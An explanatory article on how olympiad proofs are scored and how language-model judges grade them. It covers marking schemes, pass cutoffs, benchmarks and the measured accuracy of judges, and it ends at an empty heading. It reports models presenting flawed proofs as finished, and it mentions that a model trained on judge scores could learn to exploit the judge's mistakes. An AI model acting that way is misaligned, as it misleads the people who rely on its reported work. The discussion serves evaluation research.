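# Grading olympiad mathematics with language models: the 0–7 scale, the pass mark of six, and what a pass shows

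## How olympiad solutions are scored, and where language models come in

In a mathematical olympiad, students solve a few hard problems and write out their reasoning in full. The best known is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants get three problems on each of two days and four and a half hours a day to solve them. Graders give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect paper earns 42. AI companies now report their results on the same scale. In July 2025 the IMO's president confirmed that a Google DeepMind system had earned 35 points and praised its solutions on behalf of the graders (Dawn, 2025). A year later the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026).

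Olympiad graders never see most of the solutions that AI systems write. Researchers run their models on contest problems, collect hundreds or thousands of solutions, and leave much of the marking to another language model, called a *judge*. The judge reads a problem and a solution, often with some supporting material, and returns a score. How informative the score is depends partly on the judge and partly on the scale, which contest organisers designed for human graders marking school students' work.

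### What a problem asks for

Some olympiad problems state a fact and ask for a proof, while others ask the solver to find an answer and prove it correct. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each kind.

Their "prove that" example comes from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The task is to prove that, for any fixed positive integers k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every sufficiently large odd number n. The case k = 2 is easy because n² = ((n − 1)/2) · 2n + n, so the two digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, and both exceed d once n is large enough. With n = 101, the base is 202 and the digits of 10,201 are 50 and 101. A full solution needs an argument that covers every k. There is no final answer to look up, since the conclusion is already in the question.

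The "determine all" example comes from the 2024 IMO. The task is to find all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for every sufficiently large n. The answer is the single pair a = b = 1, and a few minutes of trying small numbers will suggest it. For that pair the divisor is always 2, while for a = 1 and b = 2 it alternates between 3 and 1.

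To show that no other pair works, let m = ab + 1, which shares no factor with a or b, and let φ(m) be the count of integers from 1 to m that share no factor with m. By Euler's theorem, a raised to the power φ(m) leaves remainder 1 when divided by m. Now choose a large n that is one less than a multiple of φ(m). Then a · aⁿ leaves remainder 1, so a(aⁿ + b) leaves the same remainder as 1 + ab, which is 0. Since m shares no factor with a, it must divide aⁿ + b. By symmetry, m also divides bⁿ + a. So m divides g, and therefore divides aⁿ + b for every large n. When n is a large multiple of φ(m), aⁿ leaves remainder 1, so ab + 1 divides b + 1, which forces a = 1. Swapping the letters gives b = 1.

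An olympiad grader awards points for that paragraph. The pair (1, 1) on its own is worth little or nothing.

### The seven-point scale in human hands

Every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) has its own *marking scheme*, a list of what earns points and what loses them. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, a Chief Coordinator directs the writing of the schemes, and a Jury of national team leaders approves them before the contest. After the contest, each country's leader and deputy assess their own students' papers, while the host's coordinators assess the same papers independently. Two coordinators then meet the country's representatives and try to agree on each score. If they can't agree, the case goes to the captain responsible for that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the Jury.

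The leader argues for the student, and the coordinators try to hold one standard across all the countries. Coordinators sometimes help the student too. In *Contest Rules FAQs*, a coordinator from the 2020 contest recalls offering more points than the leader had asked for in quite a few cases, after deciphering a passage that matched an item in the marking scheme. Smaller contests use a simpler process. At the United States Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), two or three graders read every solution and discuss it until they agree on a score, and a problem captain settles the difficult cases.

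The individual scores have conventional meanings. The list below follows *Contest Rules FAQs*, which is an unofficial guide written from the American side.

| Score | What it usually means |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | The student has solved the problem |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the student could have repaired |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the centre of the argument |
| 3 or 4 | Rare: two-part problems and strange cases |
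| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
| 1 | Significant progress, more than routine |
| 0 | Special cases, busy work, pages of writing that lead nowhere |

Graders in this tradition first decide whether the student has essentially solved the problem. Chen (2025) explains the custom in *Guidance for problem captains*, which is for people who write marking schemes for USEMO. If the student has essentially solved it, the paper starts at 7, loses points for faults, and ends between 5 and 7. Graders call this a "7−". Any other paper starts at 0, gains points for real progress, and usually ends no higher than 2, which makes it a "0+".

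As a result, the points for separate parts of a solution need not add up to the score for the whole. If a problem has two halves, a student may get 2 points for either half and 7 for both, which graders write as 2 + 2 = 7. A student who forgets the base case of an induction may lose a point from an otherwise complete solution, but proving only the base case may well earn nothing. In the scheme for a hard geometry problem from 2020, the separate steps are worth 1, 1 and 2 points, but a student who completes all of them gets 7.

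Chen's examples also show that the final answer counts for little. A 2021 USEMO problem asks for all integers n ≥ 1 such that 2ⁿ − 1 has exactly n positive divisors. The answer is 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 and 32. A student who writes only this list gets 0, as does one who also rules out every odd n above 1. The first step that earns points is a proof that one of the factors in a certain factorisation must be a perfect square, which is worth 2. An otherwise correct proof that ends with a wrong list loses one point and gets 6.

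Chen defends this strictness by arguing that a student's total should be roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Otherwise, a student who solved no problems could collect partial credit on several and outscore a student who solved one. Strict grading leaves weaker students with very low scores, and Chen concedes that this may discourage them.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents IMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level tests that Google DeepMind built for language models. Its guidelines for human graders describe the same pattern, with the great majority of olympiad solutions scoring either 5–7 or 0–2. The paper gives no counts and cites an earlier version of Chen's guidance, so the claim rests on the experience of contest graders. That experience is probably enough to support the claim for American contests.

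It is shakier for the IMO itself. Chen describes the IMO as more generous with partial credit than American contests. Blogging as vEnhance (2024), in *Against exploitable rubrics*, Chen goes further and complains that IMO schemes increasingly cut the 7 points into chunks and simply add them up. Adding makes the middle of the scale much easier to reach. Ma and colleagues print a scheme of this kind for a 2025 USAMO problem about the roots of a polynomial:

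- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for a pigeonhole argument (there are more polynomials than positions for a zero coefficient, so two polynomials share a position)
- 2 points for deducing that two neighbouring coefficients vanish
- 2 points for a closing lemma

A solution that stops after the pigeonhole step can get 3, a score Chen would expect only in unusual cases. Under a different marking scheme, the same solution could get 2. So scores in the middle of the scale are rare partly because of how people write marking schemes.

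### Answer grading and proof grading

*Answer grading* is the easiest way to mark a solution. It checks only whether the final result matches the *reference answer*, the problem's known correct result, and not how the solver reached it. For the greatest-common-divisor problem, the reference answer is the pair (1, 1).

Even comparing final answers takes some care. "All real numbers except −4" and "(−∞, −4) ∪ (−4, ∞)" are the same answer, but a program that compares them as text will not match them. Luong and colleagues therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to build a grader they named AnswerAutoGrader. Their prompt tells the model to extract the final answer from a solution, do any algebra needed to compare it with the reference answer, and return "Correct" or "Incorrect". The model must not grade the reasoning or give partial credit, and it must mark a solution incorrect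 if it finds no clear final answer.

To test AnswerAutoGrader, experts labeled 800 answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. The grader agreed with the experts on 791 of them, or 98.9%. The paper presents this figure as the accuracy on correct answers, but it is the overall accuracy. By the paper's own counts, the grader accepted 517 of the 525 correct answers, or 98.5%. It also accepted one of the 275 answers that the experts had marked wrong. Answer grading was therefore already close to solved with a 2025 model.

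Some of this success comes from careful preparation of the problems. AnswerAutoGrader works on 400 problems that Luong and colleagues chose or rewrote so that each has one short, checkable answer. For example, they changed a geometry problem that asked for a proof that an angle is 45° to ask for a third of the angle in degrees. Another problem asked whether a certain integer exists, and because anyone can guess "yes", they asked for the smallest such integer instead. Much of olympiad mathematics is hard to rewrite this way, and they point out that even where a short answer exists, guessing it is often far easier than deriving it.

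*Proof grading* means scoring the whole written argument. The judge may have a *reference solution* (a complete correct solution, such as the argument above with φ(m)) and the marking scheme. Even with both, the judge cannot grade only by checking whether a proof matches them, since a student or a model can prove the same result by another route.

In the greatest-common-divisor problem, a solver might write "choose n one less than a multiple of m" where the proof needs a multiple of φ(m). The rest of the text can stay the same and the answer is still (1, 1), but Euler's theorem no longer applies and the step fails. A grader has to notice the missing φ and decide whether it was a slip of the pen, which might lose a point, or a sign that the solver misunderstood the theorem, which should lose more. Another solver might never mention that m shares no factor with a. This is true and takes one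 line to check, but sensible graders could disagree about whether the omission matters.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulty in similar terms. A competition proof is a long chain of steps, and one mistake or omission can invalidate everything after it or change how much partial credit the solution deserves. The judge must find the flaw and work out how it affects the grade. Because proofs are harder to grade than short answers, Luong and colleagues used different methods for the two in their published results. They used AnswerAutoGrader to score short answers. They also built a proof grader on the same Gemini model and gave it reference solutions and grading guidelines, but they relied on human experts for their main proof results.

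Proof-checking software such as Lean can verify an argument mechanically once a person or a model has written it in a formal language. But olympiad solutions, like most proofs in teaching and research, are normally written in ordinary prose, which someone still has to judge.

### Passes, mistakes and the solutions that test a judge

Human experts grade proofs well, but they are slow, and few research groups can afford them for every experiment. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, points out that the expense recurs because researchers have to use the same judge throughout a study while they change the model under test. Some systems also repeatedly criticize and revise their own proofs, and need a new verdict at every step. Grayzel paid about $162 per thousand solutions to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge, and about $1.60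 per thousand to use the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Ma and colleagues also want to use a judge's scores as rewards to train models to write better proofs. The model in training could then learn to exploit any systematic mistake the judge makes.

Many studies reduce the judge's score to pass or fail. A solution *passes* if it gets at least 6 of the 7 points. This *cutoff* allows a slip the solver could have repaired, but little else. A *false pass* is a solution that the judge passes and the human grader fails, and a *false fail* is the reverse. If the judge gives 6 to a solution that a human marked 4, that is a false pass, although the scores are only two points apart. If the judge gives 7 and the human 6, this measure counts no error, because both scores are passes.

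Counting such errors requires solutions that people have already graded, and researchers have published several collections of them. Experts graded these solutions with varying amounts of cross-checking and no team leader to argue for the solver, so the grades are not quite what IMO coordination would produce. Graders also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their grades.

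*IMO-GradingBench*, by Luong and colleagues, contains 1,000 solutions to 30 problems, each with a human score from 0 to 7. The solutions come from internal models that Google was testing before the 2025 IMO, and the team chose roughly equal numbers of good, nearly good, partial and worthless ones. By Grayzel's figures, a judge that failed every solution would agree with the human graders 65.9% of the time, which means the humans passed 341 of the 1,000.

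*ProofBench*, from Ma and colleagues, has 435 solutions to 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, with one solution per problem from each of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the marking schemes, and the team's experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Five experts then scored the solutions, using the schemes as a guide and giving credit for valid alternative approaches. Of the solutions, 41% were scored by more than one expert, and the experts settled their differences by discussion.

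*Trojan-Bench* is much smaller, with 48 solutions. Ospanov and colleagues took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems, chose a target score for each new version, and inserted errors that should lower it to that score under the marking scheme. Two annotators worked on the resulting solutions. Because the researchers know where each error is and how many points it should lose, they can see which kinds of mistake a judge misses. However, planted errors don't show how often a model makes such mistakes in its own proofs.

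## Right answers with and without a sound argument

A solution is right for the right reasons if its final answer matches the reference answer and its written argument proves that answer. A *sound solution* is an argument that proves its conclusion, apart from small faults the solver could easily fix. A *coincidental answer* is a correct final answer that the argument does not prove.

When a problem requires an answer, the argument usually has two halves. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2026) includes a problem about rooks on a 2025 × 2025 board, where two rooks attack each other if they share a row or column and no other rook stands between them. The task is to find the largest number of rooks the board can hold if no rook may attack four others. Rooks on every border cell obey the rule, since each attacks only two or three others, so 4 · 2025 − 4 = 8,096 rooks are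 possible.

No arrangement does better. An interior rook must be the first or last rook in its row or column, because otherwise it attacks four others. So in at least one direction, every cell between it and the edge is empty, including the border cell. Two interior rooks can't share such a border cell, since only one rook can be, say, the leftmost in its row. There are therefore at least as many empty border cells as interior rooks, so the total never exceeds 8,096.

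A solver who finds the border arrangement and stops has the right number but only half of the argument, and answer grading still gives full credit.

### How a right answer can lack support

The commonest route is probably a pattern read off small cases. Luong and colleagues give an example in which the task is to find every polynomial P with leading coefficient 1 such that, for all nonzero real x,

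P(x) + P(1/x) = ½ [P(x + 1/x) + P(x − 1/x)].

The model tried degree 2 and found x². It tried degree 4 and found x⁴ + bx² + 6 for any b. It asserted that odd degrees and degree 0 fail, wrote that it still had to rule out everything else, then repeated what it had found and gave its final answer. The paper's commentary treats this answer as wrong, but its general formula reduces to the same list when the leading coefficient is 1. The missing step is short, since for any degree n greater than 4 the coefficients of xⁿ⁻⁴ on the two sides differ by n(n − 1)/2, which is not zero.

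Models also reach right answers without sound arguments on harder problems. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs graded by people. In one, xAI's Grok 3 Mini had to prove that three points lie on a triangle's inscribed circle. It considered an equilateral triangle, mentioned calculations for other specific triangles, attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding, and concluded that the result holds for all acute triangles. The statement is true, but the solution gives no reason to believe it beyond those cases.

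A solver may also restrict the search without justification, for instance by considering only linear functions or only the case where all the variables are equal. The worked example below contains this error.

Errors can cancel, as when a solver counts every pair twice and later loses a factor of two. A single false step can also land on a true statement. Dekoninck and colleagues print a passage in which DeepSeek-R1 works with positive numbers a, b and c whose product is 1, and looks for a lower bound on

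(a + b)/(a + b + 1) + (b + c)/(b + c + 1) + (c + a)/(c + a + 1).

R1 correctly shows that the expression is at least 3 − S/3, where S is the sum of the cube roots of a, b and c, and that S is at least 3. But the second fact makes 3 − S/3 at most 2, so the two facts together don't prove that the expression is at least 2. R1 gets the direction of the bound on 3 − S/3 wrong and concludes that the expression is at least 2.

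That conclusion happens to be true. If a = p³, b = q³ and c = r³, then pqr = 1 and a + b + 1 is at least pq(p + q + r), so 1/(a + b + 1) is at most r/(p + q + r). The three such fractions add up to at most 1, and the original expression is 3 minus their sum, so it is at least 2.

A model may also have memorised the answer from its training data. Luong and colleagues tried to prevent this by rewording their short-answer problems, changing numbers and adding irrelevant details. The five models they tested on both versions scored 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points lower on the altered problems. This drop is small, and the added details may account for part of it, so memorisation probably explained only a small share of the right answers. However, a model may still recognise a lightly altered problem.

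Models can also cite supporting material incorrectly. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the same 2004 geometry problem in more than 15 solutions, many of them to problems outside geometry, and always where it seemed unable to make progress.

Finally, a solver may simply guess, which is easiest with yes/no questions like the one that Luong and colleagues reworded.

### A worked example: finding 5x by trying only linear functions

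The clearest case in IMO-Bench is a functional equation. The task is to find all strictly increasing, surjective functions g from the real numbers to the real numbers such that

g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x for every x.

Surjective means that every real number is a value of g.

OpenAI's o3 first assumed that g(x) = ax + b. Substituting this into the equation gives a² = a + 20 and ab + b = b. The second condition means a = 0 or b = 0, and a = 0 would make g constant, so b = 0. The first condition gives a = 5 or a = −4, and only a = 5 makes g increasing. The model checked that g(x) = 5x is surjective and satisfies the equation, since both sides equal 25x. It then described 5x as the only candidate under its linear assumption, but in its conclusion it called 5x the only solution without that qualification.

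The answer and every calculation leading to it are correct. But the solution covers only linear functions, and Luong and colleagues say it would earn few or no points in a competition.

A complete proof has to start from an arbitrary g. Setting x = 0 gives g(g(0)) = g(0). A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so g(0) = 0.

Now take any positive number x and apply g repeatedly. Let x₀ = x, x₁ = g(x), x₂ = g(g(x)) and so on. All these numbers are positive, because g is increasing and g(0) = 0. The original equation turns into a recurrence:

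xₙ₊₂ = xₙ₊₁ + 20xₙ.

To solve it, look for sequences of the form tⁿ. They must satisfy t² = t + 20, so t is 5 or −4, and every solution has the form

xₙ = A · 5ⁿ + B · (−4)ⁿ

for some constants A and B. If B = 0, then x₁ = 5x₀, which is the same as g(x) = 5x. So the remaining task is to show that B = 0.

Going forwards doesn't help, because 5ⁿ soon outgrows (−4)ⁿ and can keep the terms positive whatever B is. Going backwards does. Since g is surjective and strictly increasing, exactly one number x₋₁ satisfies g(x₋₁) = x₀, and it is positive because x₀ is. Repeating this gives positive numbers x₋₂, x₋₃ and so on, which obey the same recurrence. Multiplying x₋ₘ by 4ᵐ gives

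4ᵐ · x₋ₘ = A · (4/5)ᵐ + B · (−1)ᵐ.

The left side is always positive. On the right, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second switches between B and −B. If B were not zero, the right side would eventually be negative for every other m. So B = 0 and g(x) = 5x for all positive x. The same argument works for negative x with the signs reversed.

o3's solution uses surjectivity only as a final check on 5x, while the proof relies on it for the backward steps that eliminate every other function.

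A similar problem shows why the linear assumption needed a justification. If the task is to find all strictly *decreasing*, surjective g with g(g(x)) = x, trying g(x) = ax + b gives g(x) = c − x for any constant c. But there are many other solutions, such as the function that sends x to −x³ when x ≥ 0 and to the cube root of −x when x < 0. Assuming g is linear would therefore miss most of the solutions here, although it gave the whole answer to the first problem.

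### How often right answers lack a sound argument

*Proof or Bluff?* (2025) had already objected that grading only the final answer lets flawed reasoning pass. To measure how often this happens, Dekoninck and colleagues graded the proofs as well as the answers for an established set of final-answer problems.

The researchers took 112 problems from four 2025 competitions that ask contestants only for answers, and asked each model to write a full proof and mark its final answer. They kept only solutions with the right answer, generating new ones where necessary, for a total of 438. Former IMO contestants and national finalists then marked each proof correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would earn at least 5 of the 7 points, which is slightly more lenient than a cutoff of six. Combining these verdicts with how often each model gets the answer right gives an estimate of how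 often it produces both a right answer and a valid proof.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 had similar accuracy on final answers. When a valid proof was also required, accuracy fell by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3, which gave a correct proof 59.5% of the time. Incorrect proofs were more common on harder problems and most common in geometry.

Grading error may account for some of Gemini's smaller loss. Across the corpus, two graders of the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each grader is wrong about 5% of the time. If that rate applies here, roughly 3% of Gemini's right answers lacked a valid proof, rather than 8%. The same correction leaves o3 near 28%. The gap between right answers and valid proofs therefore depends heavily on the model, and grading only the final answers would have ranked these three models as nearly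 equal.

Petrov and colleagues give newer figures from ProofRank, their benchmark of 382 problems that require both a short answer and a rigorous proof. They count a solution only if the answer is right and a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, finds the argument complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met both conditions on 93.4% of the problems, so at most 6.6% could have had a right answer with an argument the judge found incomplete. For GPT-5.4, the limit is 13.7%. The true shares of right answers with incomplete arguments could be a few points above these limits, because the judge's usual mistake was to accept a solution that left out an important step.

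The gap was much wider across the whole range of models. Petrov and colleagues took 200 solutions at random and used GPT-5.4 to judge each complete proof. Checking the answer alone gave the same verdict on only 73.0% of them. GPT-5.4 was unlikely to pass a proof of a wrong answer, so nearly all the other solutions must have had a right answer and a faulty or incomplete argument. That suggests about a quarter of all the solutions had this mismatch, though the estimate relies on a model's grading rather than a person's.

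Researchers have disagreed about whether the gap between right answers and sound reasoning is smaller in better models. Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that models' answers were right about 16 percentage points more often than their step-by-step reasoning, and that the gap grew with model size. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites that result but reports the opposite for newer models, among which the largest and best had the smallest gaps. The ProofRank limits for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.4 fit the newer finding.

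At research level, the gap between right answers and sound proofs may still be large. In *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians write problems and grade the models' proofs. In a later update, GPT-5.4 scored 75% on questions with final answers but fully solved only an estimated 49% of the main problems. The questions with final answers are follow-ups to the main problems, and some may be easier, so the 26-point difference does not measure how often the model reached a right answer without a sound argument.

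A similar comparison within IMO-Bench is more misleading because the short-answer and proof problems are different. IMO-AnswerBench contains the 400 short-answer problems described earlier. IMO-ProofBench, which is unrelated to Ma and colleagues' ProofBench, contains 60 problems that require proofs, half "basic" and half "advanced".

| Model | Answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
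| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |

Subtracting GPT-5's score for advanced proofs from its score for answers gives an apparent gap of 46 points, while using its score for basic proofs gives a gap of 7. Both Deep Think systems scored higher on basic proofs than on answers, which would be impossible if the columns described the same problems graded first leniently and then strictly. The units also differ, because the first column is a share of right answers and the other two are shares of the available points.

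### Slips, terse solutions and memorised proofs

Suppose a solver gives the complete argument about the rooks but then miscalculates 4 · 2025 − 4 as 8,196. An answer grader rejects the solution even though the argument is sound, while a human grader would probably deduct one point and pass it. Dekoninck and colleagues' comparison leaves out such solutions because it keeps only right answers. It shows how often a right answer comes with a valid proof, which is a little different from how often a model gives a sound argument.

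Other slips this small can invalidate the proof. In the functional equation, a solver might write the roots as 5 and 4 instead of 5 and −4. Unlike (−4)ⁿ, 4ⁿ never changes sign, so the backward argument can no longer show that B = 0. If the solver still concludes that g(x) = 5x, the answer is correct only by coincidence.

Very short solutions cause a different difficulty. A solver might write only: "All iterates of a positive number are positive, forwards and backwards, so g(x) = 5x." An expert could rebuild the proof from this. The solver may have had the whole proof in mind, or may have guessed 5x and added something plausible. A low score doesn't distinguish these cases. The definition above concerns what the solver wrote, so the answer is coincidental in both.

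Petrov and colleagues ran the same models on the same problems with and without an instruction to be brief. When the instruction was strongly worded, the median model's accuracy fell by 10.9 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 31.7, from 93.4% to about 62%. They found that models told to be brief skipped important steps or asserted them without proof. GPT-5.6 Sol could evidently produce complete arguments for many of these problems, since it did so under the ordinary prompt.

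A model that has memorised a published proof and reproduces it correctly earns 7, because the text is sound. In 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Heavy earned 76.2% of the points (32 of 42) on the six USAMO 2025 problems in IMO-ProofBench, which were already public, but only 11.1% (14 of 126) on 18 problems that IMO medalists had newly written. Luong and colleagues suggest that some models had overfitted, meaning that they had learned particular problems rather than how to solve problems in general.

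Six problems are a small sample, and Grok returned no solution for three of the new ones, which counted as zeros. Even without those three, its score would be only about 13%. Any extra difficulty in the new problems is probably too small to explain the difference, since Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) scored 69.0% on the USAMO problems and 61.1% on the new ones. So memorisation, or something close to it, is a likely explanation for much of Grok's result.

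Models may not usually recite memorised solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues compared models' results on problems from the USAMO and the IMO shortlist, which circulate widely online, with their results on problems from less prominent contests. Models did worse on the famous problems, which are also harder. The comparison therefore can't rule out some memorisation, but it suggests that difficulty matters more.

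A student who had memorised a proof would also get 7. Olympiads limit this by setting new problems. A score of 7 is good evidence that the text is a proof, but it is evidence of problem-solving ability only if the solver hadn't already seen a solution.

### The text and the process behind it

Proof grading assesses the written solution, not how the solver arrived at it. Current models usually produce long working before they write a final solution. Petrov and colleagues score only the final solution, pointing out that it is what users see and that companies with closed models don't release the working.

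"Right for the right reasons" refers to the reasons in the submitted solution, whatever led the solver to the answer. A model could therefore try linear functions in its working, guess 5x, find the backward argument afterwards, and deserve full marks. Mathematicians often work this way. Another model could have the whole argument in its working but fail because it submitted only one line.

How to interpret a missing step depends on the prompt. If a researcher asks only for an answer, the model has no reason to write out a proof, so a thin explanation is weak evidence that it couldn't. Dekoninck and colleagues instead told models to explain every step, skip no computation, rely only on well-known theorems, and say so if they were unsure. They also warned that graders would assume a model couldn't explain any step it left unexplained. Under those instructions, a gap is stronger evidence that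 the model lacked the argument, although it may have had the argument and written too tersely.

Instructing the models to admit uncertainty had little effect. Dekoninck and colleagues analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Only 114 included a statement that the model couldn't solve the problem, and 109 of those came from o3. The models presented nearly all the rest as finished proofs, so the grader had to find the gap unaided.

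## How a judge model arrives at a score

A judge is usually an off-the-shelf language model given a long prompt that contains grading instructions, the problem and a solution. Researchers take the score from the model's reply. Luong and colleagues published the full prompt for ProofAutoGrader, their proof grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers can follow one grading call from beginning to end.

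### One grading call, step by step

The prompt begins by telling the model to act as an expert IMO grader and to mark strictly. It then defines four scores.

| Score | Label | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | Correct | A complete and rigorous solution, even if the text also contains abandoned attempts |
| 6 | Almost correct | A sound core argument with minor calculation errors or small gaps |
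| 1 | Partial progress | Substantial progress that the guidelines for this problem explicitly mention |
| 0 | Incorrect | No key step, or a fundamental flaw |

Under these definitions, a solution cannot score a 6 if it has an unjustified claim, a sketchy argument or a missing proof of a major component, even if its answer is right and its outline is plausible.

The judge model receives four texts with its instructions: the problem, a reference solution, guidelines on what earns credit in this problem, and the solution to grade. The model must assume that the reference solution is correct, but the prompt describes it as one valid approach, not the only one. If the guidelines conflict with the general definitions, the guidelines take precedence.

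The model then has to work in a fixed order:

1. Read the problem, the reference solution and the guidelines, and identify the steps that a complete solution needs.
2. Check every step of the submitted solution for errors, gaps and hidden assumptions. Here the prompt warns about solutions that only "pretend" to be correct.
3. Decide how much real progress the solution makes.
4. Compare these findings with the guidelines and the definitions, and choose a score.

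In its solution to the functional equation, o3 tried only linear functions and found 5x. The judge can use the reference solution to identify the hard part, which is ruling out every other function. In the second step, it should flag o3's unjustified assumption that g is linear. The missing proof is a major component, so the solution can't get 6. It gets 1 if the guidelines give credit for something o3 did establish, and otherwise 0.

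Finally, the model writes out its reasons and puts its score between a pair of tags. A short program reads the number from the first such pair in the reply. The prompt requires the model to use the tags only once, because if the model tagged a provisional score and later revised it, the program would record the provisional one. The model may choose only 0, 1, 6 or 7, although human graders of the same solutions could use the whole scale.

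Extracting the score from a judge's reply rarely causes problems. Grayzel used a lightly adapted version of this prompt, with the reference solution but without the guidelines. Fewer than 2% of calls failed to return a readable score at first, either because of temporary limits on requests or because the model used up its 32,000 tokens before reaching a conclusion, and Grayzel reran those calls. Only four replies in the study gave a score outside the four allowed values.

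### Measuring a judge's error

Ma and colleagues used ProofBench to compare many ways of setting up a judge. Their judges could give any whole number from 0 to 7. The study reports five measures of error and agreement, including mean absolute error and bias. For a problem with n solutions, let yᵢ be the expert's score for solution i and ŷᵢ the judge's score. Then

mean absolute error = (1/n) · Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|

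bias = (1/n) · Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)

The published figures are averages of these values over all the problems.

Suppose the expert gives three solutions 7, 1 and 0, and the judge gives them 6, 3 and 1. The judge's errors are −1, 2 and 1. Its mean absolute error is 4/3 points, and its bias is 2/3, so it is lenient. An inaccurate judge can still have zero bias, for example if it gives one solution 3 points too many and another 3 too few.

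The error also depends on which solutions are graded. The best design in the study had a mean absolute error of 0.926 on ProofBench, but only 0.431 on proofs by two small models. About 70% of those proofs deserved 0, which made them easy to mark.

### What the judge has to read

Ma and colleagues gave six judges the problem and the solution, along with a reference solution, a marking scheme, both, or neither. The table shows the mean absolute error in points. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so these values are outdated, but the study remains the fullest comparison of this kind.

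| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

Good context did not make up for a weak model. Llama 3.1 70B, which the researchers tested separately, had an error of 3.212 with both documents, nearly twice o3's error with neither. The reply format, which puts the score before the written assessment, may also have handicapped GPT-4o. Unlike the other five models, GPT-4o does no long reasoning before it replies, so it had to give a score before writing any argument for it.

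For every judge, the marking scheme helped much more than the reference solution, partly because the experts had used the same schemes to set their scores. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new schemes with the same prompt, o3's error with both documents rose from 0.964 to 1.156. With schemes written by o3, it rose to 1.196. Both errors are still lower than the 1.330 o3 had with the reference solution alone. So roughly half of the scheme's benefit came from telling the judge how to divide the points, and the rest from dividing them as the experts had.

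In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found much less benefit from a marking scheme. They asked a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to pass or fail 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, and took the majority of five verdicts on each. Of the proofs it passed, 22.9% were correct when it had no marking scheme and 24.5% when it had one.

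The scheme did help on problems with a final answer. Among the solutions the model passed, the share with the right answer rose from 60.4% to 92.3%, probably because the scheme included the answer and comparing answers is easy. To judge whether a proof satisfies a scheme, the model still has to follow the proof, which this model often couldn't do. The verdicts were also only pass or fail, so a scheme was less useful than it is when a judge must choose between, say, 2 and 4.

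### Why a reference helps

Without a reference, the judge has to work out which steps are hard. Ma and colleagues compared the scores o3 gave with neither document to those it gave with both. For weak proofs, which experts had scored 0 to 2, o3 with neither document gave about 1.7 points too many on average. For strong proofs, scored 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with both. Its scores bunched towards the middle of the scale, as one would expect from a grader that can't tell how far a solution has got.

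The effect was related to whether o3 could solve the problem. On problems where its own proof had earned 2 points or fewer, o3 judging without context overscored by 1.4 points on average. One example is a solution from the 2022 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates. With both documents, o3 identified that an inequality at the centre of the proof failed for some values, and gave 1 point. Without them, it described the proof as essentially correct and gave 7. The researchers read the 20 solutions where the scores with and without the documents differed most, all by at least 4 points. In 80% of them, the proof was presented in a sophisticated way but contained a fundamental logical error.

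Grayzel suggests that a reference solution reduces the work a judge has to do. In that study, two cheap open models made pass/fail decisions about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro when all four had one. Naik and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question without references and found that cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the best ones.

Context still matters for newer models. Ospanov and colleagues tested 14 models, many of them from 2026, on Trojan-Bench with both documents and with neither. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if the judge and the human always give the same score and about 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The highest kappa was 0.53 without the documents and nearly 0.70 with them.

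### When the solution takes another route

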